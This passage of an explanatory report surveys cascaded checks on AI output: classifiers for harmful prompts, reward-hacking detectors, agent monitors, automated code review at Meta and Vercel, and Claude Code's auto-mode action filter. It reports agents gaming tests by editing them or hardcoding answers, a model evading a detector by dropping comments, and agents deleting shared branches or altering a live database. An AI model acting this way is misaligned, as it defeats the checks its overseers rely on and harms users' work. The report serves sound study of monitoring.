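| Flagged by both, all of Opus's false alarms shared | 40 | 5,709 | 3.5 |
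| Flagged by both, false alarms independent | 40 | 652 | 29 |

Adding Haiku makes the experts either slightly less productive or six times as productive, depending on how much its false alarms overlap with Opus's. Opus raised only two false alarms and Haiku four, too few to show which effect is real. A team that wants to combine two checks has to measure this overlap on its own good outputs, which are plentiful. The two budgets also need separate calculations, because a stage that saves too little money to justify the bad outputs it misses can still be worthwhile if it reduces the number of false alarms that experts have to review.

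When a team runs two checks side by side and flags whatever either one flags, shared misses reduce the number of bad outputs caught. Between them, Opus and Haiku rejected 34 of the 55 wrong patches, whereas independent reviewers with the same recalls would have rejected about 42. A cascade works best when its checks agree on bad outputs and disagree on good ones.

### Anthropic's experiment with harmful prompts

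In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested many first stages in front of the same compute-intensive check. Their paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, describes how they tried to detect prompts that seek instructions for biological weapons from a language model.

Of their first stages, a *linear probe* needed the least computing. While a language model reads a prompt, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a score, which adds almost no computing to what the model does anyway. The best of these low-compute probes scored every token (a word or piece of a word), kept a running average of the scores, and used the highest value that the average reached. A plain average over the whole prompt worked worse, because a short dangerous passage barely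 changes the average of a long text.

The researchers also retrained only the last layer of the large model and trained separate smaller models for comparison. They did all the training on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get harmful answers from another model.

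The real costs are confidential, so the researchers used illustrative ones, expressed as a percentage of the cost of the large model that the classifiers protect. The probe cost 0.1%, the retrained layer 4.25%, and the separate models between 0.6% and 25%. On its own, the retrained layer was about as accurate as the separate model that cost 25%, and the probe's accuracy fell between that of the models that cost 2% and 9%. The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

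In the two-stage tests, the second stage was always a classifier built from the full large model, whose compute counts as 100%. The researchers varied how many prompts the first stage passed on and added up the compute for both stages as above. They counted only harmless prompts, because harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic. If the first stage passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the cascade uses 5.1% compute with the probe and 9.25% with the retrained layer. The best cascades cut compute by more than a factor of 10 without a significant loss of accuracy.

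With many first stages, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the strongest classifier alone over a range of thresholds. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors. When the first threshold is low, the weak model removes many harmless prompts that the strong model would have wrongly flagged, and hardly any harmful prompts that the strong model would have caught. Viola and Jones gained speed but no accuracy when they split one face detector into stages, whereas the stages here were different models with partly different errors.

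Later results on this extra accuracy are mixed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put a probe in front of Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe decided clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and passed only uncertain ones to the language models. The combination made fewer errors than the language models alone, and passing on more prompts than the optimum raised the error rate again, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested cascades on more general classification tasks. Most were not clearly more accurate than the better of their two stages, so it is safer to expect only the savings from a cascade.

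The 2025 experiment used a fixed set of attacks, written by people who had no knowledge of these classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a first stage may give attackers an easier target, because a prompt that the weak model confidently classifies as harmless never reaches the strong one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later put a production version of the design to that test. The first stage of an earlier cascade was a small language model that cost about a third as much as the second stage. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage and accounted for 77% of the total cost. The production version replaced it with a nearly free probe that sends on 5.5%. Our formula predicts that this change cuts the total from 43% of the second stage's cost to 5.5%, a reduction to about an eighth, and the team reports the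 same reduction. The probe's errors are also less correlated with the second stage's than another language model's would be, and the final decision on escalated cases combines the scores from both stages.

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on this system and made 198,000 attempts, and the team counted one serious breach. An earlier system that ran a single compute-heavy classifier on everything had two serious breaches in 226,000 attempts. These counts are too small to show that the cascade is safer, but they give no sign that the lightweight first stage made the system easy to breach.

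### Cheating that shows in the code

For AI-written code, the closest equivalent to the face detector's fast first stage is a check for one kind of bad output, *reward hacking*, in which an agent makes its tests pass without doing the task.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a small open model, Qwen3-8B, at programming-contest problems. They counted an output as bad if it attempted a shortcut, such as weakening a test or copying the expected answers into the program, whether or not the shortcut worked. One detector that needed very little compute used 15 features of the code's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. When the agent could edit the tests, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.988. In that setting, 98.2% of the cheating involved changing the test file, which is easy to see.

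When the agent could not edit the tests, the same detector did no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.500. The agent now cheated inside the solution, which the detector's 15 features did not pick up. Adding seven features that check the program for inputs and outputs from the visible tests raised the area to 0.973. Computing all 22 features takes about a millisecond. Combined with probes on the model's activations, they caught 99% of shortcuts with 1% false alarms, in about 8 milliseconds.

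A check with these rates would make an excellent first stage, because 99% of good outputs would skip the second check. It could not replace the second check, because at a base rate of 0.1% only 9% of its alarms would be real. The rates were also measured under favourable conditions. The agent was prompted to pass the tests by any means necessary, and about a fifth of the attempts in the test data were shortcuts. The language model that labelled the attempts was also given a comparison of the syntax trees, so the detector and the labels relied on some of the same evidence.

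A first check can also stop working once a model is trained against it. Jiang and colleagues used a detector based on word counts to penalize a model during training. The model kept cheating but largely stopped writing comments, and the area under the detector's curve fell from 0.96 to 0.14, far worse than chance. The 22-feature detector kept working over the same 240 training steps.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a much more general detector, a language model with only 14 million parameters, on records of agents working at a command line. Its task was to detect runs in which the agent earned its reward by exploiting the task's checker. It caught 83% of these runs with a 5% false alarm rate, and the area under its curve was 0.947. On a subset also given to GPT-5.4, a large language model, the small model caught 91% at that false alarm rate and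 GPT-5.4 caught 71%. By a rough estimate, the small model costs a ten-thousandth as much per run.

However, it relied on what the agents wrote about their own work. Without that text, the area fell to 0.62 and recall to 9%. A version trained only on commands and their results reached an area of 0.76 and recall of 23%. It detected agents that searched for the checker's files, but missed those whose commands looked like ordinary exploration. When another model reworded the agents' reasoning in 30 detected runs, 7 were no longer detected.

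A language model had rewritten the agents' messages in the cheating runs to remove open references to hacking, but the honest runs apparently kept their original wording. The detector may partly have learned to recognise the rewriting, which would also help explain why it did so badly without the text.

Combining the versions with and without reasoning text would have helped little. Of 167 cheating runs, one version caught 143 and the other caught 74, only 7 of which the first had missed. Flagging every run that either version flagged would have added 7 catches and 43 false alarms to the first version's results.

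### Watching an agent's steps

Another quick source of evidence is *telemetry*, a running record of which tools an agent calls, what they return, how long each step takes and how similar the steps are. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn the pattern of healthy runs and raise an alarm when a run departs from it. A bad output here is a failed run. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and collecting the data takes another 0.7. The tests covered 2,823 runs, many with faults Dubey had inserted.

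The monitors caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in a loop, depending on the collection of runs, but at most 20% of agents that had received the wrong document in any collection. An agent working from the wrong document is harder to catch because it behaves like a healthy one, without the unusual repetition of a loop. The monitors also needed recalibrating for every system. A monitor trained on one model's runs raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs.

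Simple rules did better than the statistical monitor where the task allowed them. One rule recalculated an agent's reported total from the figures it had received, and another checked that the agent had made every tool call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63. Dubey had written the rules after looking at failures in those data, but on 120 later runs they still caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Zero out of 64 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would still be a high false-alarm rate when failures are rare. These rules come close to a first check that takes little compute and almost never misses a failure, but somebody has to know in advance which steps a task requires, and a request to fix a bug seldom lists them.

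Dubey also compared the monitor with a language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge caught all 21 cases in which an agent had abandoned its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which someone had corrupted the agent's information. The monitor caught all the corrupted cases. If a cascade required both checks to flag a case, at least 82% of the corrupted cases would get through, so checks with such different strengths should run side by side.

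Assumptions about the second stage can also make a cascade look better than it is. In simulations, Dubey first assumed a judge that catches 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. Calling it only on suspicious steps kept 82% of the detections and needed 8% of the calls. The real judge caught 55% of failures with 5% false alarms. With those rates, the cascade still reduced the number of calls, but it kept only 43% of the detections.

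### Patches that leave something out

Reward hacking and endless loops leave traces, but omissions leave nothing to see. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 ordinary patches that GPT-5.4 wrote for real issues in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed their project's official tests, which the agent had not seen, and 76 of those 101 left out something that the issue required.

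One Django issue was a request to reject values other than true and false in a certain kind of query. The agent's patch checked whether the value was in (True, False) and included its own test. But the patch still accepted the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. The edit is in the right place and reads well, so only someone who thinks to try 1 will notice the gap.

The researchers tested how well weak reviewers, mostly small or older language models, could judge such patches. An 8-billion-parameter model that saw only the edits missed all nine omissions in a first set. Given structured notes on what might be missing, it caught 70% of the bad patches in a later set but also rejected 75% of the good ones. When it received the official test results, it caught 98% and rejected no good patches. Model size mattered less than this evidence, since a 235-billion-parameter model given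 the notes but no test results caught only 28%.

Nobody has the official tests when a new patch arrives, so Guo, Gu and colleagues built a cascade from evidence that a team could produce itself:

1. Reject the patch if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if automatic analysis finds an error that the patch caused.
3. Have a language model write a test for the issue, and keep the test only if the original code fails it. Then accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
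4. Leave the remaining cases to the 8-billion-parameter model, which votes five times and may abstain.

On 121 new patches by GPT-5.4, the cascade caught 76% of the bad ones but also rejected 66% of the good ones. On 59 patches by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 80% and 67%. Because the two rates are so close, a rejection is only weak evidence that a patch is bad. About 74% of all the GPT-5.4 patches were bad, compared with about 76% of the rejected ones, a lift of less than 1.04.

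The first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 cases. The other 85 went to the weak reviewer, which caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. Rejecting a patch because it failed a generated test was right 82% of the time, so a failure is a good reason to flag a patch. Accepting a patch because it passed was right only 30% of the time. One test covers only a small part of what a patch should do, so a pass is a poor reason to clear it.

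The Claude reviewers were newer and could run code, yet even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without using its reasoning step, and 6 of these were wrong. Its memory of Django may also have led it to accept wrong patches. It accepted 71% of them in reviews that drew on memory of the official fix and 46% in other reviews, although harder patches could also explain this difference.

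Across all models and effort levels, these reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments named the defect that made the patch wrong. A first stage could therefore use the comments as well as the final verdict. If it forwarded every patch that a review either rejected or raised a specific functional concern about, it would have forwarded about 74% of the wrong patches, averaged over all nine settings, instead of 41%. It would also raise more false alarms, but the increase is unknown because Shen and colleagues did not count how often the comments on correct patches raised similar concerns.

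### Which defects show on the surface

The table orders the defects in these studies by the evidence that reveals them, starting with evidence a program can find without running the code.

| Defect | Evidence that reveals it | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened or deleted tests | The test file before and after | Area under the ROC curve 0.988 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Expected answers copied into the program | Values shared by the program and the tests | Area 0.973 | Jiang and colleagues |
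| Agent stops without an answer | An empty or unfinished last step | 7 of 7 caught | Dubey |
| Missing branch in the logic | A test of the missing behaviour | 27% caught without one | Guo, Gu and colleagues |
| Plausible but wrong figure | An outside source for the figure | Invisible to telemetry | Dubey |
| Behaviour that the request leaves open | Knowledge of what the author wanted | Experts and tests may disagree | Shen and colleagues |

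The problem in the last row affects the labels. For 32 of the 55 wrong Django patches, a language model judged that the stricter test checks behaviour not requested in the issue. Some of the reviewers' apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable decisions. More computation can't settle such a case if the intended behaviour is missing from the request.

A company's bad outputs will usually be a mixture of these kinds. Suppose 30% of bad outputs leave visible traces, and a surface check catches 99% of those. It flags the other bad outputs at the same 5% rate as good ones, so its overall recall is about 33%. If the company can run the costly check on only 5% of its outputs, using the surface check to choose them catches more than six times as many bad outputs as choosing at random. If it can run the costly check on everything, adding the surface check first would miss about two-thirds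 of the bad outputs that the costly check would have caught.

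## What happens when low-risk changes skip human review?

In most of the examples so far, automated checks determined what experts should read first. Meta and Vercel also use such checks to decide which changes can skip human review. A change that the checks rate as low-risk can then go live with any defect it contains.

Meta's system combines its checks in the opposite way to a face detector, where any stage can discard a window. At Meta, any stage can send a change to a human, so a bad change skips review only if every stage misses it. This also causes more false alarms, because one wrong alarm is enough to send a good change to review. A further check adds protection only if it catches bad changes that the others miss.

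### A score that began with code freezes

Meta developed its Diff Risk Score to relax *code freezes*, periods such as the winter holidays when it stopped most changes to avoid outages. Experts used to choose which parts of the code to protect. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on past changes. The experts' choices would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that led to incidents, a lift of only 1.4. Holding back the same number of changes, a statistical model of risky files would have caught 56%, and a model that scored whole changes 60.8%.

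Meta used the second model during a winter freeze and held back 16% of changes. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went live and incidents fell by 52%, so incidents per change fell by about two-thirds. Other things may also have changed between the two winters, but the result gave Meta a reason to use the score more widely.

In 2024, Abreu and colleagues compared the regression model Meta was then using with language models trained on past changes. The table shows the share of incident-causing changes that the models caught at three settings. The last two columns are for the best language model.

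| Changes flagged | Caught by regression | Caught by language model | Lift | Left among unflagged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 5.2 | 73.8% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 4.2 | 57.7% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 1.8 | 11.5% |

Flagging the riskiest 5% of changes gives the highest lift, so it is the best of the three settings for a team with few reviewers. The last column matters more when deciding which changes can skip review. Even the setting that Adams and colleagues use as an illustration, which flags 10% of changes with a lift of 6, misses 40% of the changes that cause incidents. A company that skipped review for the other 90% would have to accept that no human would review those incident-causing changes.

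Flagging half of all changes cannot give a lift above 2, but the unflagged half is much safer. In the 2024 test, about 35 of some 90,500 changes in the safer half caused incidents, or 1 in 2,600, compared with 1 in 335 in the riskier half.

By August 2025, Meta had found 19 uses for the score. During a major event with a partner in 2024, its developers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked. (At Meta, *landing* a change means adding it to the company's code.)

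### How RADAR clears a change

RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, uses the score as one of several checks. In outline, the process has six steps:

1. Identify the source. A change comes either from a person or from one of three kinds of automation. The first is a fixed transformation, such as reordering import statements. The second is a transformation in which a language model writes the edits for each piece of code. The third is a *runbook*, a prepared prompt that tells an AI agent how to do one type of task, such as removing unused code.
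2. Apply the eligibility rules. A runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and people must have rejected or reverted few of its changes. It also has a daily limit, between 10 and 2,000 changes. A human author must have a suitable role or enough experience, and must belong to a group that responds when the software fails.
3. Run static checks, which examine a change without running it. They exclude open-source code, code under financial-reporting rules, and, for human authors, changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files.
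4. Compare the Diff Risk Score with a threshold.
5. Have a language model read the change. It can accept the change only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as formatting or extra logging, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single warning sign, such as a logic error or a security hole, sends the change to a human.
6. Require deterministic validation, meaning checks with fixed rules, such as automated builds and tests.

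The order of RADAR's steps varies with the type of change. For human-written changes, for example, it checks the test results early. Fixed transformations skip the risk score and the language model because someone has already approved the transformation as a whole.

The thresholds are percentiles, so P5 admits only the safest 5% of changes and P50 the safer half. By default, human-written changes must meet P5, changes from a runbook with a good record P50, and changes from other AI sources P20. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so much that it in effect relies on the language model.

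An automated change that passes every check lands after a delay, during which a person can reject it. The author of a human-written change can land it immediately and have it reviewed afterwards. If that change also meets stricter criteria, it needs no review.

The language model may be a weak check on its own. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's AI reviewer, a version of which RADAR uses, on 208 changes with a known problem and 90 clean ones. The reviewer flagged only 24% of the problematic changes. Its combined score on all 298 changes implies that it also wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean ones. A newer tool flagged 58% of the problematic changes, but by the same calculation it wrongly flagged about 38% of the clean ones.

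RADAR's recall could be higher than 24% because its rule for accepting changes is stricter. It sends a change to a human if any part falls outside the safe categories, even when the model detects no mistake. But human reviewers had caught all the problems in this test, so the model clearly misses some problems that humans catch.

### What happened to the cleared changes

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. It reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day. Adams and colleagues report that developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and that RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

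Both rates are per reviewed change, and so count changes that never landed and couldn't have caused an incident. If all the reverts and incidents came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high. The ratios would still be low, at roughly one-half for reverts and 1 in 31 for incidents.

Adams and colleagues report that changes that skipped human review had a 35% lower median time in review than human-reviewed changes. They also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long to close.

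After Meta loosened a threshold from P25 to P50, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and 26.31% passed the first of the two decisions it makes on human-written changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold let more changes through without making them less safe. But they give no approval rate from before the threshold was loosened, and their safety figures combine all 535,290 reviewed changes instead of comparing the two periods.

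A low average incident rate can hide the effect of loosening a threshold. Suppose that the safest quarter of changes causes 2% of all incidents and the next quarter causes 10%. Moving from P25 to P50 then doubles the number of cleared changes but multiplies the incidents among them by six. The cleared changes as a group would still look safe, with an incident rate about a quarter of the company's average. To judge the new threshold, Meta would need the incident rate for the changes between P25 and P50.

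### Were these changes safer from the start?

RADAR selects changes that seem unlikely to fail, so they should fail less often than others no matter who reviews them. This effect can be large. In the 2024 test of the Diff Risk Score, changes in the safer half caused incidents at about one-eighth the rate of those in the riskier half. Peer review was standard for all of this code, so the gap came mainly from how the changes were selected rather than from better review.

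The eligibility rules widen the gap further. A runbook that causes an incident loses its eligibility, and its later changes count among the "other changes" in the comparison. Many of RADAR's changes are also routine work such as removing dead code, and Adams and colleagues describe them as qualitatively different from typical human-reviewed changes. The ratio of 1 to 50 is therefore good evidence that RADAR picks safe changes, but not that automated review catches as much as a human would.

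Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted over time. Statistical tests show that the differences in reverts and incidents are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they can't correct for selection. In a footnote, the paper reports that experts examined each incident and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is its most direct evidence on the effect of skipping review, although it depends on judgements made after the event.

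A company can decide whether to skip review without knowing how RADAR compares with a human, because reviewers can't prevent more incidents than the cleared changes cause. If about 0.2% of other changes at Meta cause incidents, as in the data from Abreu and colleagues, then about 1 in 25,000 RADAR-reviewed changes causes one, or 1 in 15,500 if we count only landed changes. At the $25 per review assumed earlier, human review would cost between about $390,000 and $625,000 per incident prevented, even if reviewers caught every dangerous change. For most incidents, the company would probably do more good by spending that money on reviewing riskier code.

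This argument covers only harm that Meta records as an incident. It also depends on the cleared changes staying as safe as they have been. If Meta loosens the thresholds or its agents start making different mistakes, the calculation will need new figures.

Random assignment would deal with the selection problem, and Meta has already used it for risky changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took the riskiest 5% of changes over five weeks, 15,794 in total, and randomly gave about half an extra reviewer. Authors who tried to land one of those changes without approval also saw a warning, which they could bypass. Compared with the control group, authors in the treatment group abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes fell below the high-risk threshold. Processing time rose by less than 0.5%.

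Paraspatki and colleagues point out that these outcomes are only proxies for safety, because a lower risk score doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. But since the extra reviewer was assigned at random, we can attribute the differences to the new process. Meta could run a similar trial on low-risk changes by sending a random share of those that RADAR clears to human reviewers.

Another experiment at Meta shows why a low-risk label isn't enough. In spring 2026, the company began letting some authors approve their own changes if automated checks found that the code matched what they had asked the AI for and contained nothing that needed closer attention. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to these changes. But developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes, even though the checks should have selected changes that were less likely to be reverted.

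The higher revert rate may not mean that the changes were less safe. Teams volunteered for the experiment, and only 78 authors a week were completing the process by late spring, so a handful of reverts could account for the difference. Teams can also revert a change as a precaution or because their plans changed. But the higher rate still makes the count of zero defects weaker evidence of safety.

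### Vercel's experiment

Vercel used a simpler system in its largest code repository, which holds the company's website, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and a human used to have to approve every one. Changes took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. More than half of the approvals had no comment, and reviewers approved 18% of changes in under five minutes.

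Vercel now uses one of Google's Gemini models to label each change as high-risk or low-risk. The model reads the edits, title and description, and must quote lines from the code before it gives a label. Changes to payments, security, logins, infrastructure or data integrity count as high-risk, while changes to styling, documentation, tests and switched-off features count as low-risk. Changes to 100 or more files or to specially protected files always go to a human, whatever the model's label. Each assessment costs about 5 cents.

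The model labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes. These percentages show only how often the label matches the subject of the change, so they don't measure recall for bad code. A styling change counts as low-risk because a mistake in it does little damage, even if such mistakes are common. Vercel sorts changes mainly by the size of the potential harm, whereas Meta's score estimates the probability of an incident.

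Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labelled changes without affecting how people worked, while the team spent about three weeks improving its instructions. In the second, the model posted its label and reasons on every change, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, low-risk changes no longer needed a reviewer.

Before starting, Vercel decided to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times the normal 1.7%, if the number of rolled-back releases tripled, or if the team turned against the system. Setting these conditions in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but the limit on reverts was generous. If it applied to the whole repository and only the 58% of changes that skipped review became worse, their revert rate could have risen from about 0.4% to about 6% before the experiment stopped. Vercel also judged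 the changes that skipped review against a stricter limit of 1%.

The system now merges 58% of pull requests without a human reviewer. Of 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, developers reverted none. They reverted 2 (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk changes that people had reviewed anyway.

This is a fairer comparison than the one for RADAR, because the model had labelled both groups as low-risk. If Vercel had compared the revert rate of the 671 changes with its normal rate of 1.7%, skipping review would have looked like a large improvement, even though most of the difference came from selecting low-risk changes.

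Some selection remains because people chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed. If authors asked for a review when they were unsure of their work, the reviewed group contained the more doubtful changes, which would make skipping review look safer than it is. Some teams asked for reviews because they valued working together, which need not bias the result.

Chance is also a plausible explanation. If review made no difference and the two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 changes, both would land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for changes that skipped review could be as high as 0.6%, above the rate in the reviewed group.

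The "reviewed" group also received little visible review. About 70% of the voluntary reviews contained no comments, so only around 150 of the 513 changes got any written feedback. The experiment therefore mostly compares skipping review with silent approval. That was the right comparison for Vercel, which wanted to replace a process with many silent approvals, but we can learn little from it about what a careful reviewer would have found.

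Reviewers' average load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, about what we would expect if 58% of pull requests no longer needed human review. For large high-risk changes, the wait for a first review fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, which Vercel attributes to reviewers having more time. The labels may also have contributed, since reviewers could now see that a change was risky and why.

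Reviewers may still approve bad changes even when they have more time for risky ones. During the experiment, the only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a human had approved.

Reviewers may spend part of the saved time on additional code. Each active author submitted 46% more changes per week once changes could merge faster, so the review budget has to cover a larger volume, even though a smaller share of changes needs human review.

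Other companies let a smaller share of changes skip human review. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that 19.2% of all changes do, and any engineer can still ask for a human review.

### Defects that reverts and incidents leave out

Reverts and incidents mostly capture failures that somebody notices, traces to a particular change and considers serious enough to act on. Many defects don't meet all three conditions. Adams and colleagues note that developers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that the cause can be unclear when several changes land close together.

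Of 947 fixed bugs in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), 22% took more than a month to fix. The median for those was 121 days, during which the faulty code remained in use. Adams and colleagues don't state how long they followed each change, and neither does Vercel. If Vercel counted a change as safe after a week or two, it would have missed these slow failures in both of its groups.

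Other problems remain in the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI-written changes had introduced into real projects and found that 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. Some were more than nine months old. The issues range from real bugs, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, to poor habits, such as overly broad error handling, which can hide other errors. Developers rarely undo a change because of a poor habit, so a revert rate would barely reflect most of these issues.

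At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reverts also fell slightly as a share of all changes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that growing volume dilutes the figure. A revert comes after the change it undoes, so when the number of changes rises every month, each month's reverts make up a smaller share of the total.

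Low-risk changes may be especially prone to unnoticed defects. Both companies treat added tests as safe, and a test rarely causes an outage directly. But suppose an AI agent adds a test that passes whatever the code does. Months later, a developer breaks the code, the test passes anyway, and the company blames the resulting incident on the developer's change. The change that added the useless test still counts as a success. Meta guards against part of this problem by excluding runbooks with "test" in their names.

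Review also improves code that would never have caused an incident. Meta's runbook tool was landing about 3,000 changes a week, and people revised roughly 41% of them before they landed. Some of those revisions may have been matters of taste, while others may have made the code easier to maintain or corrected small mistakes. If RADAR clears such changes, the revisions no longer happen, and the loss is unlikely to show up in the revert or incident rate.

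Fewer people will also know the code, because reading other people's changes is one way to learn it. Adams and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for now, since RADAR clears mostly routine changes, but they expect that this may change as it clears more. A company that skips reviews today could then have fewer people able to judge the risky changes that still need human review.

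## What do two-stage filters for dangerous actions and malicious code catch?

Meta and Vercel screen finished changes, but AI agents also run commands while they work, and a command can delete or publish data before anyone reviews the code. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users for approval before it ran a command or edited a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and according to Anthropic, people stop paying close attention after a while. To avoid the requests, users could confine the agent to an isolated environment, which takes effort to maintain, or turn the requests off, which removes the protection.

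In March 2026, Anthropic added *auto mode*, in which a language model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. A bad output here is an action that the user has not authorised. In past incidents at the company, one agent deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, and another tried to alter a live database. Anthropic tuned the filter mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions like these, in which an agent tries to help but does more than anyone wanted.

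### Which actions reach the filter

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once. Anthropic's reason is that users can review them afterwards with version control, which records every change.
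3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages, both of which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The action runs unless the model flags it. If it is flagged, the model rereads the same material with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before deciding. Because the input is almost identical, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

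Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of its actions, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

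### What each stage keeps

Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second row describes the whole filter. To find the second stage's own rates, we have to divide by what reached it:

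- False alarms kept: 0.4 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 4.7%
- Real overeager actions kept: 83 ÷ 93.4 ≈ 89%
- Synthetic leaks kept: 94.3 ÷ 98.2 ≈ 96%

A flag from the first stage multiplies the odds that an action is bad by about 11 (93.4 ÷ 8.5), and confirmation by the second stage multiplies them by another 19. A later stage usually does worse than the one before it, but this one does better, probably because the model can reason before it answers.

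The false positive rate is well established, since 0.4% of 10,000 actions is 40. The miss rate is much less certain because it corresponds to only 9 of 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.) The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those are subtler, the true miss rate is higher.

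In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

### Why a false alarm costs so little

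When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It usually finds one, so a typical false alarm leads to a single retry and takes no human time. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The second stage keeps these interruptions rare. A session would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 checked actions at a false positive rate of 8.5%, but only after about 5,000 at 0.4%.

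Retrying is riskier when the block was correct. Suppose an agent responds to each block with another dangerous action, and the filter has a 17% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real chance may be lower, because the attempts would resemble each other, so the filter would tend to catch or miss them together, and because Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block. But the 17% is a rate per action, and the risk over a whole session can be higher.

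The limit on blocks also no longer stops unattended runs. At launch, Claude Code ended them when they reached the limit, since there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the agent now keeps working, although the blocked action still doesn't run.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and later extended it to terminal and editor sessions on every plan. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with new evidence from a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which the filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands researchers planted.

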